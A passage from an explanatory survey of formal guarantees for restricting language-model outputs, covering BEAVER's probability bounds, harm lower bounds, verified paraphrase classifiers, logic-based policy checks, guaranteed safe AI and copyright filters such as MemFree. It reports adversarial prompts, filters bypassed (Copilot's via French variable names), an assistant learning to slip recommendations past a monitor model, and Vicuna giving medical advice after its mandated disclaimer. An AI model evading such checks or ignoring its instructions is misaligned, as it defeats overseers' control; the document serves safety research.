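At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved point with the highest probability. If the answer there is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Wadhwa and colleagues call this a forward pass and count these passes to measure how much computation BEAVER uses. "It depends", at 0.10, might split into "It depends on" at 0.07 and the finished answer "It depends." at 0.03. The bounds stay the same because both are still unresolved. BEAVER later gives "It depends." to the oracle. If it passes, the lower bound rises from 0.70 to 0.73, and if it fails, the upper bound falls from 0.88 to 0.85. The interval never widens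 and always contains P, so the developer can stop at any time with a valid result.

The search normally ends when no unresolved point has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, which is unrelated to the ε in a domain certificate. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one point at a time can reach the same tolerance with fewer forward passes. An unfinished answer is always at least as probable as any of its continuations, so a verifier has to expand every unfinished answer with a probability above ε to reach the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

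At any length, fewer than 1/ε unfinished answers can have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes, however large the vocabulary is.

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved answer but not their total probability. A thousand answers with a probability of 0.0003 each are all below a tolerance of 0.001, but together they leave 30% of the probability unresolved. Paraphrases can split the probability in this way, which further limits what anyone can prove.

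Paraphrase often prevented BEAVER from proving that harmless answers were harmless in an experiment with two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the test for toxic text, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 103 cases for one model and 301 for the other. BEAVER certified the answers that followed as safe in 45 of the 103 cases and in only one of the 301. It rarely certified them as risky either. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, and most of the phrasings were individually too improbable for BEAVER to reach.

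### What BEAVER's three oracles check

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They used 300 prompts per task, each of which combined an ordinary test request with instructions that pressed the model to comply.

| Task | An answer fails if | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | it contains one of 3,294 listed email addresses | 16 tokens |
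| Insecure code | it matches one of 26 regular expressions or 38 patterns of code structure | 32 tokens |
| Toxic text | a classifier called Detoxify gives any beginning of it a score of 0.5 or more | 32 tokens |

The email addresses come from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. This oracle is a blocklist, so the proof limits how often an answer contains a listed string. The oracle doesn't flag an answer that writes an address with "at" and "dot" in words, reveals a home address, or gives an email address that isn't among the 3,294. The oracle for code is also a list, although its patterns are more flexible than phrases.

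The length limits matter too, because BEAVER treats an answer as complete when it reaches the limit. Sixteen tokens are enough for any address on the list, but not for a polite introduction followed by the address, so an answer that reveals the address at its twentieth token passes. A bank's assistant often writes several paragraphs, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers greatly increase the number of possibilities to search.

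The next table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left open.

| Model | Private data | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
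| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER settled 94% of the private-data cases, where a model that complies writes just an address, but 54% of the code cases, where many different continuations are plausible. The toxicity results differ greatly between models. Since the prompts were designed to cause failures, none of these figures show how the models behave with ordinary users.

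### Compared with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete answers at random. The first time this verifier draws an answer, it adds the answer's exact probability to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound, depending on the oracle's verdict. Its bounds are also certain, but it wastes computation whenever it draws the same answer again. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky, 1.2 times as many for code and 7.6 times as many for toxic text, and used fewer forward passes in both tasks. For private data, the two verifiers gave nearly the same results, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

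These figures compare two ways of reaching certainty, so they don't show that ordinary sampling would overlook most of the risky prompts. For Gemma, at least 68% of the probability in the toxicity task belonged to toxic answers, averaged over the prompts. Anyone who drew 20 answers to a typical prompt would expect about 14 toxic ones, which is strong statistical evidence that the true share is above 10%. The sampling verifier can't use this evidence because it counts only the exact probabilities of the answers it has drawn, and these may add up to very little. BEAVER's advantage matters more when failures are rare, or when a developer needs a result with no chance of error.

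BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code or toxic text and 3.5 seconds for private data. By working on 32 prompts at a time, it finished all 300 for a task in under 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two for the largest model. Greater precision takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B's code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100.

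### What the proof assumes

BEAVER's results hold for one set of model weights and one way of choosing tokens. The main tests used the model's probabilities without adjustment, but many services adjust them to favor the more likely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code test on Qwen3-4B with typical adjustments, the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9. When the model always took the most probable token, no prompts were open and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85. A developer should therefore verify the model with the settings that the service will use.

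The paper describes the bounds as deterministic, but two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on three to six of the 300 prompts. The model's server had returned slightly different probabilities in each run. Each proof applies only to the probabilities from its own run, and a prompt close to the threshold could get a different verdict in another run.

A developer can't run BEAVER on every prompt that customers might type, so Wadhwa and colleagues define a large collection of prompts, draw 300 at random and calculate a confidence interval for the share that BEAVER would certify as risky. With 95% confidence, this share was at least 42% for each of the five models in the private-data task. The paper's introduction gives 42% as the minimum for all three tasks, but in its detailed results the lowest figures are 27% for code and 14% for toxic text.

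The guarantee is now statistical, even though the verdict on each prompt isn't. It is a measured rate, so it holds only for prompts like those in the collection. It wouldn't apply if someone invented a new way to get a recommendation, which is the case domain certification covers.

The experiment with reasoning models suggests that developers shouldn't rely on reading the reasoning instead. In the code task, some chains of reasoning contained a draft that passed the oracle, but BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

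### Bounds that can only show danger

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also search the tree of answers to one prompt, but only for harmful ones. The probabilities of the harmful answers they find add up to a lower bound on the probability of harm. If the search misses some harmful answers, the bound is lower than it could be but still correct.

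This lets them guide the search with methods that nobody has proved reliable. They run the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each text. The difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless answers gives a direction associated with harm. The search favors unfinished answers that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. When the oracle marks an unfinished answer as harmful, the search adds that answer's whole probability to the bound, assuming that no continuation can make it harmless.

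BEAVER also gives this kind of bound, since one minus its upper bound on the probability of passing is the probability of the answers that failed. But it adds up the probabilities of the answers that pass as well, so it can certify a prompt as safe. Nazeri and colleagues' method can't, because a search that finds little harm may have missed some.

They contrast their bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to turn counts from a sample into limits on a probability. A single harmful answer in the tree proves that there is some risk. If none of the sampled answers are harmful, the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at zero, so it limits how large the risk is, with some chance of error, but can't prove that there is any risk at all.

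Nazeri and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 tokens per run. Sampling found no harmful answers in most runs, while the guided search nearly always proved that the probability of harm was above zero. The largest lower bound from the guided search was about one in a million, and many were below one in a trillion. When sampling found harm, its lower bound was much more informative. For one prompt about breaking into a neighbor's wireless network, 10% of the sampled answers were harmful and the interval's lower bound was 2.7%. The guided search gave about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the same prompt. Both bounds can be correct, but a developer would recognize a serious problem only from the sampling result.

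A positive lower bound is unsurprising, since a model without cutoffs on its token choices gives every possible text some probability. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model can't be certified as safe, which follows if "safe" means that harm is impossible. But a bank that accepts a risk of one in a billion couldn't determine from a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ whether the model is safe enough, because the true probability could be above or below the bank's limit. The harmful answers may be more useful than the bound, since a developer can use them to train the model further.

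Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the method on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with two models and roughly the same budget as BEAVER. For code, it certified 12 and 13 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxic text, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

Nearly all the oracles in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments are short lists of words. The list for prompts about explosives has three acids, including the one in vinegar. The list for prompts about wireless networks has three software tools. One answer that this second list marked as harmful warned that breaking into a network without permission is illegal, then named a common program for working with network traffic.

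## Can a restriction on meaning be written down precisely enough to prove?

A proof covers a property exactly as someone has written it down, in what engineers call a specification. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, which is why BEAVER relies on an oracle. Amer and colleagues add that a policy becomes a definite set of outputs only once somebody specifies it, and that enforcing it perfectly doesn't show it was the right one.

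### Four ways to write the bank's rule

The table lists four specifications the bank in the example might try for its rule against recommending particular investments. For each, it gives a recommendation that the specification permits and a harmless answer that it forbids.

| No answer may ... | Recommendation it permits | Harmless answer it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| contain an investment's name and a word for buying | "Put your savings into the biggest shipping company in town." | "I can't say whether you should buy Halden Shipping." |
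| state that the customer should buy, sell or keep a particular investment | "If it were my money, it would be in Halden Shipping by Friday." | "You should keep your bond until June if you want the bonus." |
| make the customer noticeably likelier to buy a particular investment | Any recommendation that the customer ignores | "Halden Shipping doubled its profits last year." |
| be one that most of the bank's compliance officers would call a recommendation | Any recommendation that most officers overlook | Any answer that most officers misread |

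The bank could prove the first property today, but it is a blocklist and has the usual faults. The second is closer to the rule, but it misses the sentence about "my money", which doesn't state that the customer should do anything. Adding "or imply" to the specification would cover that sentence, but someone would then have to define "imply". "Halden's shares are cheaper than its competitors'" implies a recommendation if the customer asked what to buy, but implies little if the customer asked for a list of prices.

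The third specification ignores wording and looks at the effect. For an answer w and an investment i, it might require that

P(the customer buys i | w) − P(the customer buys i | no answer) ≤ 0.01.

To calculate these probabilities, the bank would need a model of how its customers react to everything the assistant might write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar rule, that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. It concludes that a robust specification would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

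The fourth specification probably comes closest to what the bank wants. But the officers can't read every possible answer in advance, so the bank would have to train a model to predict their verdicts, and any proof would be about the predictions.

A substitute of this kind can be accurate in ordinary use and still fail when an AI is trained to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the bank trains its assistant to please customers while avoiding whatever the model of the officers flags, the assistant may learn to give recommendations that the model misses.

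### Proving that a classifier treats paraphrases alike

The bank could specify examples instead of defining "recommendation". For instance, it could require its classifier to flag "You should buy Halden Shipping" and every paraphrase of it. Nobody can list all the paraphrases, but the classifier works on vectors that represent the sentences. A verifier can prove that the classifier treats every vector in a region the same way, even though the region contains infinitely many.

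Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tested this method on two classifiers that check what users ask a chatbot. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which the chatbot has to answer honestly. The other recognizes medical questions, so the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The method could in principle also check a filter on a model's answers.

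They built regions in two ways. The simpler region is a cube around one sentence's vector, containing every point whose coordinates each differ from the sentence's by at most a small number ε. For the other, a program or a language model first rewrites the sentence several times, with typing errors, changed word order or new phrasing. The region is then the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the versions, running from the lowest value to the highest in each coordinate. Casadio and colleagues also rotated the coordinates first to make the box fit more tightly.

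Here is an invented example with two coordinates, a and b.

| Sentence | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| "You should buy Halden Shipping." | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "Halden Shipping is the one to buy." | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| "I'd put money into Halden Shipping." | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The box runs from 0.60 to 0.70 in a and from 0.10 to 0.35 in b. Suppose the classifier flags a sentence when 3a − 2b − 1 is above zero. Within the box, the lowest score is at the smallest a and the largest b, where it equals 1.8 − 0.7 − 1 = 0.1. Since this is above zero, this one calculation proves that the classifier flags every point in the box.

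A real classifier is a neural network, and its formula changes from one part of the space to another, which makes the lowest score much harder to find. Some verifiers work through the cases exactly, while others use faster approximations that sometimes fail to prove true statements. Casadio and colleagues tested both kinds on one medical classifier with the same set of boxes. ERAN, an approximate verifier, verified 57.4% of the boxes, and Marabou, an exact one, verified 82.2%.

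#### Why a proved region may contain few sentences

A proof about a region is useful only if real sentences fall inside that region. Casadio and colleagues therefore generated thousands of rewordings and counted how many fell inside any region, whether or not ERAN had verified it. The table compares this with the share of regions that ERAN verified before the classifiers had any special training.

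| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (ε = 0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cubes (ε = 0.05) | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One large box for all the sentences | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

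The small cubes have the best proof results but contain almost no rewordings. Only ten of the 11,209 medical rewordings fell inside one, because the vectors have 30 coordinates and a rewording is outside the cube if even one coordinate changes by more than 0.005. Someone who read only the columns of proved regions would choose these cubes, but their guarantee covers almost nothing except the original sentences.

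Although every sentence has a vector, most vectors don't belong to any sentence. No program can list the sentences whose vectors fall in a given region, so people can't tell what the specification covers by reading it.

Boxes around rewordings do better, especially for medical questions. Casadio and colleagues improved the results by training the classifiers on the hardest points in the boxes and discarding rewordings whose vectors were too different from the original's. Using Marabou, they found proofs for 73.5% of the best medical classifier's boxes, which contained 70.6% of the rewordings. For robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%.

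The 70.6% may be less impressive than it appears. The researchers built the boxes from 16 rewordings of each of 989 sentences, or about 15,800, and they seem to have counted nearly the same set, since the test total was 15,530. A box always contains the points used to build it. If so, this would explain why the share of rewordings inside is so close to the share of boxes proved, and we would learn little from the test about new rewordings.

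#### When the wrong sentences are inside

A region can also contain sentences that mean something else. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot collection. One judged that 78% still belonged in the same category as the original, and the other said 70%.

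Such mistakes rarely affected the final regions. At most three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained a known sentence from the wrong category, and none of the medical boxes did. One such sentence was "You a chump". The count includes only sentences the researchers had generated, so the boxes may contain others from the wrong category.

Negation is a problem for the bank, as it was with VALID's guide. Suppose "You should not buy Halden Shipping" has the vector (0.66, 0.15). This point is inside the box in the example, so the proof guarantees that the classifier will flag the sentence as a recommendation to buy. The proof is correct about the classifier, but the flag is a false alarm because the sentence advises against buying.

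The proof also leaves out the language model that turns sentences into vectors. The smallest version of that model had 22 million parameters, while the classifier had only two small layers. Casadio and colleagues say that the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in a modern language model, so they propose verifying a small classifier placed in front of the large model.

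### Translating a written policy into logic

Many of a bank's rules consist of conditions that logic expresses well. Suppose the bank waives its withdrawal fee if and only if an account has been open for at least 12 months or the customer is over 65. A checker can test what the assistant tells customers about the fee in four steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and rewrites it as variables and rules. The variables here are the number of months, the customer's age and whether the bank waives the fee. The rule is: waived if and only if months ≥ 12 or age > 65.
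2. An employee reviews the rules, tries them on examples and corrects them.
3. When the assistant answers a customer, a language model translates the conversation into the same variables.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, compares the translated answer with the rules.

For example, a 70-year-old who opened her account eight months ago asks about the fee, and the assistant tells her she won't pay it. The translation is months = 8, age = 70 and waived = true. The solver replaces the last statement with its opposite, waived = false, and finds that this contradicts the rule and the customer's details. The answer therefore follows from the policy. If she hadn't given her age, the fee could be waived or not, and the solver would report that the answer depends on missing information.

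AWS sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, in the same product as its word filter and denied topics. It made the service generally available in August 2025 and advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. Even at 99%, the bank would get 1,000 wrong verdicts a day if it checked 100,000 answers a day.

The solver's logic is exact, but a language model translates the text into variables, and the proof doesn't cover that translation. Suppose a 40-year-old customer writes that she opened her account "last spring", and the model enters 12 months when the true number is eight. The solver will correctly prove from that number that she owes no fee, and the assistant's answer will be wrong. AWS reduces this risk by comparing several translations of the same text and reporting an ambiguity if too few of them agree. This can catch a mistake by one model, but not a misreading that all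 the models share.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to train better translators for mathematics. Their system would translate a theorem from ordinary language into logic and then try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, and the translated theorem helps to prove others just as the original does, the system would treat the translation as correct and learn from it. This seems a reasonable test for mathematics, where theorems depend on one another. It would be much weaker for the bank's fee, because a rule with 10 months instead of 12 is just as consistent.

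Logic adds very little to the rule against recommendations. The bank could define a variable called "recommends" and require it to be false for every answer. The language model would then have to determine whether "If it were my money, it would be in Halden Shipping by Friday" counts as a recommendation, and the solver would only look up the result. Narrower variables might help, such as whether the answer names an investment, whether it praises that investment and whether the customer asked what to buy. An employee could then see which variable was set wrongly. But a language model would still set each one, and the bank would have to notice for itself that checking for praise misses advice to sell.

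### Answers with a fixed meaning

Another approach is to let the model produce only outputs whose meaning someone has already established. Requiring an output to include a particular sentence is not enough, because the model can add other text. Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna to answer every medical question only with a statement that it wasn't authorized to give medical advice. In several cases it wrote the statement and then gave the advice anyway, so a filter that only checked for the statement would have passed these answers.

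The bank can prevent this with an allowlist of, say, 300 approved answers. The model outputs only a number from 1 to 300, and a simple program displays the matching answer. The compliance officers need to judge only those 300 answers, so nobody has to define "recommendation" for every possible text.

Each answer has to be acceptable after any question. "Yes" is a bad choice because the customer may have asked whether to buy Halden Shipping. "Yes, you can open a joint account" may confuse the customer if the model picks it by mistake, but it doesn't recommend an investment.

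This assistant could not explain a bond in simpler words, combine two answers or handle a situation the employees hadn't foreseen. If the 300 answers cover 80% of what customers ask, the bank has to refuse the other 20% or pass those questions to its staff. Casadio and colleagues propose a compromise, in which a verified classifier sends risky questions to a tightly controlled system and a language model answers the rest. The bank could use approved answers for questions about investments and let the model write freely about opening hours. The guarantee would depend on the classifier, because any investment question it missed would go to the unrestricted model.

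To look up account information, the model can write a query such as `balance(savings, 2026-09-30)` in a small formal language whose definition specifies what each query does. If the language has no command for moving money, and the database gives each customer access only to her own accounts, the bank can prove that no query will transfer funds or reveal somebody else's balance. Masking tokens during generation can ensure that the model writes only valid queries. But if the customer asked about her checking account, the query above is valid and still returns the wrong balance.

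The gap is smaller when the request is formal too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that translates programs from one language into another. The specification is that the new program must behave like the old one, which already defines that behavior precisely. Even that specification can be difficult to write down when the two programs have very different structures.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

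Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens in the world after an AI system acts. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

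For the bank, the specification might require an answer to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading a customer to lose a tenth of her savings. The world model would have to describe how customers respond to answers and how markets move.

The paper's main argument is that tests can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is persuasive about the value of theory, but a bridge is easy to specify because it has to stay up under a given load, which engineers can measure.

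Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every situation). A rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, such as one of AWS's denied topics, is at level 2. The "recommends" variable would fit at level 4, which covers rules in logic that rely on a trained network for some of their concepts.

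They acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general, and they offer several partial solutions. A developer can learn the specification from data about people's preferences, but the data usually fit many specifications, and the learned one is hard to interpret. A developer can also use a stricter condition that is easier to state, but it forbids some safe behavior.

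Their most practical suggestion is to specify the behavior of the whole system. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a correctly recognized pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision and require that a self-driving car avoid one. Similarly, the bank could require that no order reach the stock exchange without the customer's signed confirmation. This works when the harm is an event the system can detect, but a customer who acts on bad advice may place her order through a different bank, where the system can't detect it.

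#### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics argue that such proofs can't cover the real world because biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with those rules, they say, a prover would need more accurate data about starting conditions than anyone could collect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

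They give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved within the model should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.1% for each answer the bank's assistant gives, the guaranteed probability is 37% after 1,000 answers and about 0.005% after 10,000. The real probability may be much higher, but a guarantee over a long period requires an extremely accurate model.

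They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if it can, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because a swindler can predict his victims well without a theory that anyone could check, and an AI system might do the same. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

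It suggests specifying a set of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them they do. For the bank, the result depends on which actions are in the set. If the set includes a customer buying Halden Shipping after reading any answer, whatever it says, no answer is safe. If the set excludes this, the bank has assumed how customers will behave, which is what it wanted to find out.

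The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then criticize the assumptions, but it doesn't make them any easier to confirm.

#### Disagreement about what is within reach

Dalrymple and colleagues list some tasks they consider easy enough to attempt soon, including building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs involving biology could require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

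The two positions may be compatible, depending on what the proof has to show. Proving that a synthesizer rejects every sequence on a fixed list requires no biology, since the list is an ordinary blocklist, but a proof that it can't make anything dangerous would require a reliable way to predict what a sequence does, and biologists have only begun to develop the tool for that.

They disagree more directly about whether systems with guarantees could compete with systems that have none. Dalrymple and colleagues believe they could, partly because AI could take over much of the skilled work of writing proofs. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety. He thinks anyone who built only such tools, and gave up generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

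Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, launched LawZero in June 2025. The nonprofit plans to build an AI system that estimates how likely another system's action is to cause harm. A guardrail could then block any action with too high an estimate. Making that estimate requires a learned model of the world and a definition of harm, so both of the problems above apply.

For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues instead recommend a specification that states a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the type of attacker it applies to. The bank might allow one recommendation in 10,000 answers to ordinary customers, and one success in 100 attempts by people it pays to break the filter. It couldn't prove that its assistant meets this standard, but it could test the assistant by having compliance officers judge a sample of the answers, and they wouldn't need a formal definition of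 "recommendation" to do so.

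## How do lists and formal guarantees compare on the same restriction?

Suppose the bank in the example has three rules for its assistant. The assistant must not copy the analysts' reports its model was trained on, place an order that the customer hasn't confirmed, or recommend particular investments. The first rule is mostly about wording, the second about actions and the third about meaning. The bank could try a list or a proof for each rule, but neither is the better choice for all three.

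### Copying protected text

Copying is still a problem. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that commercial models have output long, nearly word-for-word passages of in-copyright books.

A filter against copying is a blocklist whose entries are runs of words from protected texts. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built one called MemFree in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete an n-gram, a run of n tokens, from the training data. If so, MemFree removes the token and the model picks another. With n = 10, no output can share ten tokens in a row with a listed text.

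MemFree stores its entries in a Bloom filter, a compact table in which a lookup always finds a stored entry but occasionally also matches one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes when it held every 10-gram and 1.6 gigabytes when it held only those that occur more than once. The smaller table is based on the finding that models mostly memorize repeated text, so it doesn't cover a report that appears once.

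The guarantee is exact but narrow. A text that changes every tenth token passes, although nine tenths of it is copied. When MemFree blocked a continuation, models produced similar near-copies without being prompted to, with misspellings, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". In tests without a filter, counting near-copies as well as exact copies as much as doubled the number of memorized passages. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of near-copies, which scores overlapping word sequences, both overcounts and undercounts them.

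In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. In tests, the filter stopped Copilot from reproducing a famous function from the video game Quake when the prompt was plain, but not when the prompt was in another style, such as with French variable names. A French programmer could therefore get past the filter without meaning to.

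A near-copy isn't always a violation, because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea. The bank's assistant may therefore be allowed to report an analyst's conclusions in its own words. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) relies on this distinction, using a Bloom filter to find quoted passages and a model to rewrite them, in up to five rounds. But rewriting doesn't settle every legal question. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a story with no copied sentences can still be too close to another in character, plot or world-building, which EU copyright doctrine treats as protectable.

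A list can also reflect who may quote what, if someone keeps the records. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that a small model answering from retrieved documents copied 78.1% of the passages the policy forbade it to quote. A filter that removed documents the user had no right to open reduced this to 37.5%, and a second filter that blocked protected 8-grams reduced it to zero. However, wrong or missing labels let through 12.5% of the documents that users weren't supposed to reach.

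#### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, replace the list of texts with a comparison between models. For each protected work C, take a "safe" model that learned from data without C. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y that p can produce,

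log₂(p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)) ≤ k.

Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

P(p copies C | x) ≤ 2^k · P(safe_C copies C | x).

A model that has never seen a report is very unlikely to reproduce it by accident. If the chance is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 20, the bound is 2⁻¹⁸⁰. The bound also covers near-copies without anyone having to list them, which is an advantage over MemFree. If a customer pastes the report into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model would also repeat it, so the definition allows this. Vyas and colleagues consider that reasonable because the user supplied the text.

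They also show how to build such a model. The developer divides the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each. The combined model gives every output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model recites the one report it has memorized half the time, and the two agree on everything else:

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | After rescaling |
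|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both reports disappear. In general, k is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Here d is 0.5, so k is 1 and no text is more than twice as likely as it is under the safe model.

Keeping each work in only one half is hard. If a newspaper quoted long passages of report A, both halves may contain them. Someone has to find those quotations before training, which means searching the data for protected works, much as one would with a blocklist. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or grouping works by author, and expect the result to be approximate.

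#### How the guarantee can hold while copying occurs

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that near access-freeness can fail in two ways. The first affects the construction above. A training method could store each work under a summary of its ideas and return the work whenever a prompt matches the summary. Given a summary of report A, the first model returns the report with probability 1, while the second, trained without it, gives it a probability of, say, 2⁻²⁰⁰. The first model gives every other text probability zero, so report A is the only text whose smaller value is above zero, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. The customer receives the whole report after typing only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

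This doesn't contradict the theorem. On that prompt k is 200, so the bound is 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 1, which rules out nothing. The training method is contrived, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes a milder form of the same problem. Memorized text makes two models differ sharply on a few tokens, and this alone can make k too large for the bound to be useful.

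The second failure occurs even if k is fixed and tiny, because the bound applies to each answer separately and each answer can leak up to k bits. Cohen constructs models that meet the definition but let a user who asks enough questions recover the entire training set with a probability above 99%. A customer can similarly assemble a forbidden text from permitted answers. Cohen acknowledges that near access-freeness may still protect people in many ordinary settings.

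Cohen cites a different objection, a legal one from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that you can't defend copying a work on the grounds that you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen's own proposal protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it. Let β be a user's chance of copying in that case. The proposal has the developer train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model. If each protected work contributes to at most one item, the user's real chance of copying is at most about e^ε · β · N, where ε is the privacy setting and N is the number of protected works that contribute to the training data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million, so guaranteeing a risk of at most 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen describes the result as mostly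 of theoretical interest.

#### Lists and certificates on the same books

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, offer a version that works with existing models. They pair a large model that may have memorized books with a small safe one that learned only from openly licensed text. At each step the program mixes the two models' probabilities,

p(y) ∝ safe(y)^w · large(y)^(1 − w),

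and makes w as small as a budget allows. The budget, k per token, limits the average log ratio between the mixture and the safe model. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and a prompt that looks memorized starts in debt.

One experiment compared Anchored Decoding with MemFree on passages from 16 novels. When Llama 3.1 70B was paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, both methods could remove at least 75% of the measurable copying. At that level, 53% of the factual claims in biographies written with Anchored Decoding were correct, against 37% with MemFree. A language model rated the fluency of Anchored Decoding's output 4.02 out of 5, against 3.18 for MemFree's. Anchored Decoding ran about 1.1 times slower than the large model alone, while MemFree caused almost no delay. In the other five pairs of models, MemFree never reached 75%.

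*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates what such a budget guarantees. A text's surprisal is −ln of the probability that the safe model gives it, measured in nats. If the total budget is at least as large as the surprisal, a mixture could use it all to output that text with certainty, so the certificate places no limit on the text's probability. For 50-token passages from protected books, the median surprisal was 159.8 nats. The next table assumes answers of up to 200 tokens.

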